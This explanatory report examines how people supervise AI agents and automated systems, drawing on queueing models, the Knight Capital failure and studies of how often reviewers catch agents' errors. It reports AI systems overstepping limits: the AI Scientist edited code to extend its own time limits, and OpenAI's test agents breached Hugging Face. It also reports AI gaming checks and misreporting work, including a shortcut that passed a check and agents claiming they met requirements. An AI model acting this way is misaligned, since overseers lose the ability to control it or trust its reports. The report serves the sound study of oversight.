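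The delays can also cause more delays. A stopped car blocks the street, which puts the cars behind it in an unusual situation and may prompt more requests.

To answer 700 simultaneous requests within a minute, Waymo would need 350 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on any other day. Reducing the number of requests makes more sense. Waymo said that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. In Baum and Laux's terms, this removes an approval gate, in conditions that are rare and confusing for everyone on the road. The change is good if agents rarely corrected the cars when asked for confirmation. Waymo can check this by counting how often an agent told a car not to cross.

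### Drones without a pilot each

US rules for drones have traditionally put one remote pilot in charge of each flight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed different staff roles for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for all the company's flights, while *flight coordinators* would monitor the flights and step in when necessary. The roles are designed for operations in which software flies the aircraft and people supervise a fleet.

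Fan-out is a harder problem for drones than for taxis because a drone waiting in the air uses up its battery, while a taxi can stop at the kerb for ten minutes and only inconvenience people. Designers usually give the drone a fallback, such as returning to base if nobody answers, which makes long queues much less dangerous. The fallback doesn't save the mission, though, and a sudden storm could send a whole fleet home at once, with every drone needing the same landing site. It also doesn't help a drone that needs attention but hasn't requested it, and in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the time drones lost passed without the operator noticing that they needed attention.

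### AI agents that share one person's answers

Someone who runs several AI agents in parallel has the same kind of queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a developer whose two coding agents stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

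Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation. In each period, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search old records for it, work on other parts of the task, or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers each carry a penalty, and the aim is to keep the total low.

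An agent can go on searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. If it has no other work left, another search is worthwhile as long as

q × (h + w / a) > c

where *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, *h* the cost of the person's answer, *w* the cost of one period's delay, *a* the chance that the person is available in a given period, and *c* the cost of the search. If *h* and *w* are both 1, *a* is one half and *c* is 0.1, the agent should keep looking until its chance of success falls below about 3%. Something similar apparently happens with robotaxis. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* reports that the cars' software resolves most requests before a person responds.

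Under some conditions in the model, a busy agent should ask a person for help sooner than an idle one. An idle agent may as well search for the answer first, but searching takes a busy agent away from useful work, so it should ask at once and carry on while it waits. In one worked case, adding a single unit of other work raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%. An employer who judges agents by how rarely they ask questions could therefore end up choosing the worse ones.

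Wang and colleagues also proved that no ranking which scores each task separately can always put the right question first. Their example has three tasks:

- Task A is urgent, and there is a 75% chance that the answer is in the records.
- Task B is less urgent, with a 10% chance.
- Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can supply the answer.

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A list that sorts requests by urgency would get one of these cases wrong, because adding C changes the best order for A and B without changing anything about either request.

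One proposed rule estimates how much each task in a pair would delay the other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average result was within 0.07% of the best possible, and it beat three common rules for when to ask by 18% to 31%. We don't know how close it comes to the best possible result with 20 agents, because the exact solution quickly becomes too large to compute.

The model leaves out what took the drone operators the most time. It assumes that an agent can identify what information it is missing and that every answer it finds or receives is correct, so it excludes cases where an agent unknowingly works with wrong information, such as the wrong time zone.

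A company can also adjust how often its agents pass cases to people. Wang and colleagues mention customer-service agents at the restaurant booking company OpenTable, whose rules for doing this can change when staff are short. Passing on fewer cases shortens the queue and nominally lets each employee supervise more agents, but the customers' problems stay the same. If the agents can handle the extra cases, the old rules were wasting employees' time. Otherwise, the shorter queue comes with mistakes that the company will learn about later.

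### What nobody has measured for agents

People are already directing many agents at once, with some impressive results. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers whose output had doubled. One engineer's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, involved about 50 agent workflows in the same month. Neither figure is a fan-out, because output can double when one agent works quickly or when several work side by side, and the 50 workflows may have run mostly one after another. A port is also an unusually favourable case, since the engineer can check the new version's behaviour against the original program.

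The formula requires an agent's neglect time, and it isn't clear how to measure that. Olsen and Wood could treat a robot as active while it was moving, because their robots stopped when they were stuck. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing work at the same speed, so nothing on the screen shows that its neglect time ended when it made the mistake.

A better-known measure of agents' independence doesn't fill the gap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a chart by the research organisation METR of the length of software tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human professional, so a "two-hour" task may take an agent ten minutes. At that success rate, an agent also fails one task in five, possibly without stopping to report the failure.

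Waiting time is unknown for the same reason. When agents ask questions, it is easy to measure because the software can log when each question was sent and answered. But the time that a mistake goes unnoticed can only be measured after somebody finds the mistake, which may take weeks. In the meantime, the mistake may do more harm than a stranded drone would. Richard, Frase and colleagues point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that when agents delegate work to one another, less time passes between a failure and its consequences.

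Agents also may not fail independently, although the queueing model assumes they do. Agents that run on the same AI model may all misread the same instruction, and an outage at the model's provider would stop them all at once, much as the power cut stopped the taxis.

For agents, interaction time probably grows with neglect time. A robot that has driven for an hour needs about as much help as one that has driven for ten minutes, but an agent that has worked for an hour has usually produced more to read. Suppose the engineer needs two minutes to recall what an agent was doing, plus a quarter of a minute to review each minute of its work. If the agent runs for 20 minutes, interaction takes seven minutes and the formula gives a fan-out of just under four. If it runs for two hours, interaction takes 32 minutes and fan-out rises only to 4.75. Fan-out never reaches five, however long the agent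 can work alone. To supervise five or more agents, the engineer would have to read less of what they produce or find a quicker way to check it.

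## What can a supervisor of software see and stop in time?

An engineer who can't read everything the agents produce needs another way to notice trouble, preferably while the agents are still working. This is already hard for people in a cockpit or a control room, and software adds its own difficulties.

The most obvious obstacle is speed. An AI agent usually needs a few seconds to choose its next step, but the step itself can take milliseconds, and a single database command can change thousands of records. The effects also spread, as when a wrong price in a product database passes into the website, the invoices and the accounts through connections that are all working properly. The supervisor gets no physical warning, such as shaking, a smell or heat. Some steps are also final, since nobody can take back an email the recipient has read.

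A program is easier to pause than an aircraft and can keep a full record of what it did, and an engineer can often restore yesterday's copy of the data. How much these advantages help depends on whether the supervisor acts before the harm is complete.

### The timing condition

Supervision during execution prevents a harm only if

*n* + *u* + *s* < *h*

where *n* is the time a person takes to notice that something is wrong, *u* the time to understand it, *s* the time to stop it, and *h* the time from the first wrong action until the harm is done.

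Suppose an agent that updates customer accounts acts every 2 seconds and starts working from the wrong list. Its supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice, 90 to understand the problem and 10 to stop the agent. The agent takes 80 actions in those 160 seconds. If the 20th action causes serious harm, the harm occurs after 40 seconds, two minutes before the supervisor stops the agent.

An alert would help her much more than a better stop button. An alert that lets her notice within 10 seconds prevents 25 actions, while cutting the last step from 10 seconds to one prevents four or five. She could also stop the agent first and work out the problem afterwards. The agent would then take 35 actions instead of 80, and she could think for as long as she liked, but she would sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. If nine alarms in ten are false and each halt wastes five minutes, she loses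 50 minutes to halts for every real error.

A delay changes the result more. Suppose every 20th action is a payment, which she can't reverse, so four of the 80 actions are payments. If the payment system holds each payment for three minutes before releasing it, she can cancel all four and repair the other 76 actions later. With a hold of 100 seconds, one payment would be released before she could cancel it.

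The hold delays only the payments if the agent can do other work in the meantime. But if every later step depends on the payment having gone through, 20 actions take 220 seconds instead of 40.

A company should also set the hold by its slower responses, because people's response times vary. If they were spread evenly around the average, a hold of average length would be too short about half the time. Even a long hold only gives the supervisor a chance to override the payment, which still goes out if the supervisor is away.

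### Actions that someone can take back

The company needs to know which actions deserve a delay. Most can be partly reversed, and what matters is how much remains afterwards.

| Action | Way to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with a saved history | Restore the earlier version | Work that someone based on the bad version |
| Changing customer records | Restore a backup | Loss of correct changes made since the backup |
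| Making a payment | Ask the bank or the recipient to return it | The whole loss, if they refuse |
| Sending a message | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of what it said |
| Revealing a password | Replace the password | Anything a stranger did with it first |

Many of these remedies get worse with time. A wrong price is easy to correct until a customer orders at that price. For such mistakes, *h* in the timing condition is the time until somebody else relies on the error, and the supervisor may have no way of knowing how long that is.

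Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a checkpoint after a payment, a message or a change to a record comes too late. They would concentrate people's attention before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, and let an agent read files without interruption, because people get used to clicking through approval prompts that appear everywhere.

One review examined 63 documents about agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation) to find out how much the public can learn about how agents are supervised. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40 of them and its record of actions in 37. Only six clearly showed where a checkpoint came, and two showed how to recover from a mistake.

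These numbers don't measure how often products lack such controls, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail. Refunds, for example, are hardly relevant to a research paper about how well a model selects tools. But a company that relied on documents like these would learn much more about what an agent can do than about how to undo its actions.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

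On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market and lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened.

Knight used an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function called Power Peg. On the server the technician missed, the switch still activated Power Peg. That function no longer tracked how much of an order it had filled, so it didn't stop when the order was complete.

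- **8:01 a.m.** An internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened and the eighth server began sending orders without end. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account.
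- **After 9:30 a.m.** Staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account collected several kinds. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the router went on trading.
- **Before about 10:15 a.m.** In one attempted repair, for which the SEC gave no exact time, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.
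- **About 10:15 a.m.** The orders stopped. Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

People noticed the positions almost at once, so they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand them. If the loss had grown evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to roughly $51 million. This is only a rough guide, because the real loss depended partly on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

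Disconnecting the router would also have interrupted the customers whose orders the other seven servers were handling properly, which may explain some hesitation. The SEC also found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The technicians tried to repair the system instead. This was riskier because a repair based on the wrong explanation can make things worse, while people can usually stop a trading system safely before they understand the fault.

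The warning emails gave Knight 89 minutes to find the fault before it did any harm, but nobody had the job of reading them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by including these emails in its monitoring. The need for that is easier to see in hindsight, because staff who receive automatic emails all day have little reason to open one more.

After the opening, only an automatic limit could have stopped the trading early enough to prevent a large loss. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. At an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, before anyone could have read the number on the screen. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges.

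### Goal, plan and execution

Knight's router ran fixed code, so the company's technicians could eventually find the fault in it. An AI agent chooses its own steps and may choose differently the next time. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, calls the resulting problem a *goal-plan-execution gap*. Something can go wrong when the user gives the agent a goal, when the AI model interprets the goal and turns it into a plan, or when the model carries out the plan through its tools and revises it along the way.

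Suppose a manager asks the refund agent to clear last week's claims. The agent has to decide whether "last week" means Monday to Sunday or the past seven days. It plans to compare each claim with the customer's photo, but some photos won't open, so it approves those claims from the text alone. Its final message, "47 claims cleared", would look the same if everything had gone well.

Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective supervision of an agent:

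- **Knowledge:** the person understands what the agent can do, where its limits are and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the person can see and interpret what the agent is doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions.
- **Control:** the person can direct the work, for example by restricting the agent's tools or requiring confirmation for certain actions.
- **Intervention:** the person can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the work before errors build up.

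They argue that intervention depends on the other three, yet builders tend to concentrate on it because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The timing condition supports their argument. In the earlier example, a pause button shortens the 10 seconds the supervisor needs to stop the agent, while knowledge and observation shorten the 150 seconds before she reaches for the button.

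Showing a supervisor everything wouldn't let her catch errors in time, because there would be too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A live supervisor needs a few signs that would reveal a serious error, and choosing those signs requires knowing the particular job.

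### The fruit-fly laboratory

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing AI agents on ordinary analysis tasks. They use examples from the laboratory to show the limits of checking the agents' work afterwards, watching it live and steering it beforehand.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers at first thought the agent had succeeded, and found the mistake only when they reviewed its steps.

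Passi and Singh conclude that an auditor has to examine the method as well as the answer. That is right for a single run, but testing the agent on a second and third video might have exposed the shortcut without anyone reading its log, since one fly is unlikely to match the group every time. This test works for researchers who already know the correct answers, but most people who use an agent don't know them.

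The laboratory didn't watch its agents continuously, but its lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, showed them the kind of warning sign a live monitor could use. The task was to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two opposite waves. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the data.

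But the plot can look fine even when the labels are wrong. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The waves still alternate and the code runs without errors. If a leg changes state every ten frames, nine labels in ten will still be correct, because the shift matters only where the leg lifts or lands. Ryo's plot is a quick test for large errors, but a researcher would need to compare some lift-offs and landings with the video to find this one.

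Steering the agent included deciding how much to tell it before it started. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the required output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper programs. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run. Even a long prompt cannot rule out mistakes that its writer did not foresee. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a very detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. The scientist would then have done much of the thinking, and a success would be little evidence of how the agent would perform for colleagues who wrote shorter prompts.

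An agent may also interfere with a limit that its user foresaw the need for. When experiments run by *The AI Scientist*, a research system from Sakana AI, exceeded their time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limits. These limits lacked separation of means, because the system they restricted could change them.

Passi and Singh selected these few cases because they illustrate a problem. The cases help explain how an error gets past a careful person, but measuring how often this happens requires experiments with known errors.

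### What developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Samir Passi worked on both studies, so the studies' agreement is not fully independent.

The developers described four forms of supervision. They set instructions and prohibitions before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They talked most about review and rarely watched an agent live. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative.

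Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that live monitoring was rare because the developers split their work into small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. Using small tasks is a sensible way round the timing condition. In the earlier example, the supervisor needs 160 seconds to stop the agent and can't prevent 80 wrong actions. If the agent's task ended after 30 actions, it couldn't take the other 50. The developer then reviews the result before starting the next task. This protects against mistakes that the developer can reverse, but any irreversible action among the 30 will already have happened.

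When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it through an indirect sign, such as an agent taking unusually long. Some then found they couldn't correct it. One said that giving an agent the right information halfway through didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. An interface that lets a person send corrections to a running agent may therefore offer less control than it seems to.

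Review was demanding too. Developers found it slow to understand code they hadn't written, and whenever the agent fixed one problem they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. They coped by taking shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything odd.
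- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

A supervisor who checks only the plan doesn't see how it is carried out, so they would miss the refund agent's decision to approve claims whose photos wouldn't open. Tests are a better substitute for reading the code, if they cover what matters. One developer thought people could ignore the code completely if they took full responsibility for the tests. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the most worrying shortcut, because it removes the check where the person is least able to notice a mistake. One participant had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

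Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype that nobody will depend on, and the developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One let an agent "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read and approved every line that would go into a larger system. But the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, since developers can't report mistakes they never found. The interviews also took place in July and August 2025, and the participants gave agents fairly small tasks, a protection that is lost when someone leaves an agent to work for hours.

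### Who noticed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The published accounts let readers compare when the incident happened with when people noticed it.

| Date | Who noticed or acted |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw early signs of unexpected behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
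| 11–13 July | The incident took place, and Hugging Face stopped it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the incident without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, but staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence of the connection and the companies compared what they knew |
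| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the events of May and June. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the later dates. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) gives the dates of the incident and OpenAI's disclosure. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, Hugging Face ended the incident two days after detecting it.

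OpenAI received the July alert six days after the incident ended and took another day to connect it to the incident. Its supervision during execution therefore came about a week too late to stop the incident. The affected company noticed first, probably because it could see the effects on its own systems.

The June alert came two weeks before the incident, and somebody noticed it in time but judged that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To judge whether the on-call staff's choice was unreasonable, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Satter and colleagues that the company often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI said that the resulting article contained several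 inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

Some activity took much longer to discover. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found related activity from 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that day's event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described.

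Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes after a problem is detected, and unresolved issues will pause the work automatically, CyberScoop reports. An agent that acts every 2 seconds takes 900 actions in half an hour, so the alert may still come too late for a fast-moving error. The automatic pause is the more important change because work will no longer continue when nobody responds. But staff did respond to the alert in June, and they let the test continue. The new rule would help in a similar case only if an alert stayed unresolved until someone had explained its cause.

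## How often do people catch an AI agent's mistakes?

In 2026, several teams measured in experiments with known errors how many of an agent's mistakes people catch. Participants caught between about one in seven and two in three, depending on what they were checking and how many mistakes they had reason to expect.

### Code that passed its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. In the remaining two the checks failed, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered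 only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned almost nothing by asking how confident they were.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have worked better. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. These ratings are only useful for comparing one person's checks with each other, because some people rate themselves as thorough regardless of how they checked.

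Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of the extra five minutes probably came after they found the defect, when they had to repair the code and test it again, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that slower reviewers catch more.

Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results fit Bainbridge's worry about operators who stop practising, since people practise programming less once an agent writes their code.

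### How the defects got through

Few participants simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the task required. The misses happened at different points:

| How far the participant got | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
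| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent wrote code to keep a running total of a club member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could rerun the example, ask the agent to check its work and test a cancelled charge without seeing anything wrong. Entering a charge and then an equal refund would expose the defect, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer who tries to be more careful may only do more of the general checking that accounted for over half the misses. Asking what the agent could have misunderstood, and which example would reveal that mistake, is more useful.

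After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. They were better at recognising what their checks revealed, though they didn't check more often. Feedback may be an easy way to improve reviewers, but practice and suspicion of the experimenters may also explain some of the gain. One participant said they had suspected "a trap in the questions" after seeing the first round's results.

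### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). A failure seems to make people more alert and a single success seems to relax them again, much as people in the older vigilance experiments watched a reliable machine less closely.

The evidence for this is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people, and two more fixes would have tripled their rate. The six also always met the silent defect last in the round, and some defects were much harder than others, with fix rates from 8% to 75%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they call it suggestive rather than conclusive.

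Overall, participants fixed the silent defect about equally often whether it came before the visible failure in a round (38.9%) or after it (40%). The two subgroups add up to one fix fewer than the 40% figure implies. The comparison is also imperfect because each person went through the same order twice, so half of the "before" tasks came in the second round, after everyone had seen a visible failure in the first.

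The 39% catch rate is also hard to apply elsewhere. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, most were intermediate programmers, and nobody was going to depend on their code. Professionals protecting their own product might try harder. But two-thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, which should have made participants more suspicious than people who use a good agent every day. Participants' high confidence after missing mistakes is more worrying than the catch rate, because it would be a problem at almost any catch rate.

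### Errors in an agent's trace

People can check an agent's code by running it, but when an agent searches the web or fills in forms, they often have only its *trace*, a record of its steps and reasons. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs. They found that in 72% of them the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents rarely acted on it.

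Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who used an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

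The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace:

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Citation | The answer with a short justification, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

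Each display came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks could explain some of the differences. But participants' comments suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and a sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly. Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, which showed them where the agent had made a choice for them.

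For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking a requirement took people to the relevant text and screenshot. People who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary display. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came from people accepting two correct answers that were rejected with the ordinary display.

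People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The green ticks on the checklist may partly explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick when the agent wrongly reported meeting it in the trace. The new display made this account easier to read but added no independent information, so it did not improve separation of means. Participants could also open a browser and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, and the time saving could be due to chance.

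### What users approve

Experiments like these reveal little about how people behave once a tool is part of their working day. The best figures on that come from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code long asked users by default for permission to run commands or change files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, while *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

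Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which in effect replaces an approval gate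 with an override.

That is plausible, but not every interruption catches a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions are presumably those who found the agent useful, so their behaviour may not predict what today's beginners will do.

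*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Since these are all reports of trouble, we can't use them to work out how often automatic approval goes wrong.

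### Two reviewers with the same approval rate

A reviewer can accept 97% of an agent's requests and still catch every dangerous one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. One reviewer reads them all and rejects the five, along with 25 harmless requests she doesn't want. Another rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both accept 97%, but the second has only about a one-in-seven chance of stopping even one dangerous request.

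Most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A user who rejected a third of all requests would mostly be blocking harmless actions.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that they don't agree to everything, but it is weak evidence that they neglect the smaller requests. A plan contains many choices that a person might want to change, while a request to list the files in a folder contains almost none. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, without trusting the agent any more than before, and we can't tell which of these reasons applies from the approval rate.

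### Planted errors

An employer can learn much more by inserting a known error into the stream of requests. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, although approving the request ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it.

The share of testers who caught the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on.

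With so many testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points. But the test may not represent real use, because the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published it to support a change to its own product. The catch rate means little unless we also know how often testers blocked harmless commands, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

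In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a much higher catch rate among people without a software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The published figures imply that people who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the seven. The day was short, the approval requests described each action in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions were wrong, so participants had good reason to keep checking.

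Another group in Yan's experiment set general rules first and then saw about 11 requests instead of 18. This group blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, and participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. The groups differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that approval fatigue isn't the whole problem and that an approval system shouldn't be judged by how few requests it makes.

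A workplace can measure how often its own reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors for them to find. If the true catch rate is 80%, estimating it to within ten percentage points would take about 60 planted errors, or 12 weeks at one per working day. Reviewers who know about the test will probably look harder. That would spoil a one-off measurement, but an employer who plants errors permanently gets the extra attention as well as the data.

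Review time is an easier indicator to collect. At 240 words a minute, a 120-word request takes 30 seconds to read, so someone who approves it in three seconds can't have read it. A long delay is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the request, because they may have been doing something else. Plotting review time against the length and complexity of the requests is more informative. If a reviewer spends the same two seconds on a one-word command and on a long script, they are probably using that time to find the button. More elaborate measurements may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and heart activity, and neither reliably distinguished the defects people fixed from those they missed.

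Even an attentive reviewer can fail when a request doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose an agent asks to copy a salary table into a report and, an hour later, to email the report to a supplier. Each request might be fine by itself, but together they leak the salaries. To test whether reviewers connect such requests, an employer would have to plant a sequence of actions rather than a single, obviously dangerous command.

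Better approval requests might help people catch more mistakes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents show which files an action will touch and what will change. Its hypothesis, left for later studies, is that such previews lead to closer review and better decisions rather than only to more confidence. This needs testing, given the results of the experiment with the green ticks.

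### The cost of careful review

If an agent makes 200 requests a day and the supervisor spends 30 seconds on each, review takes 100 minutes. At a 97% acceptance rate, she rejects six requests, or about one for every 17 minutes of review.

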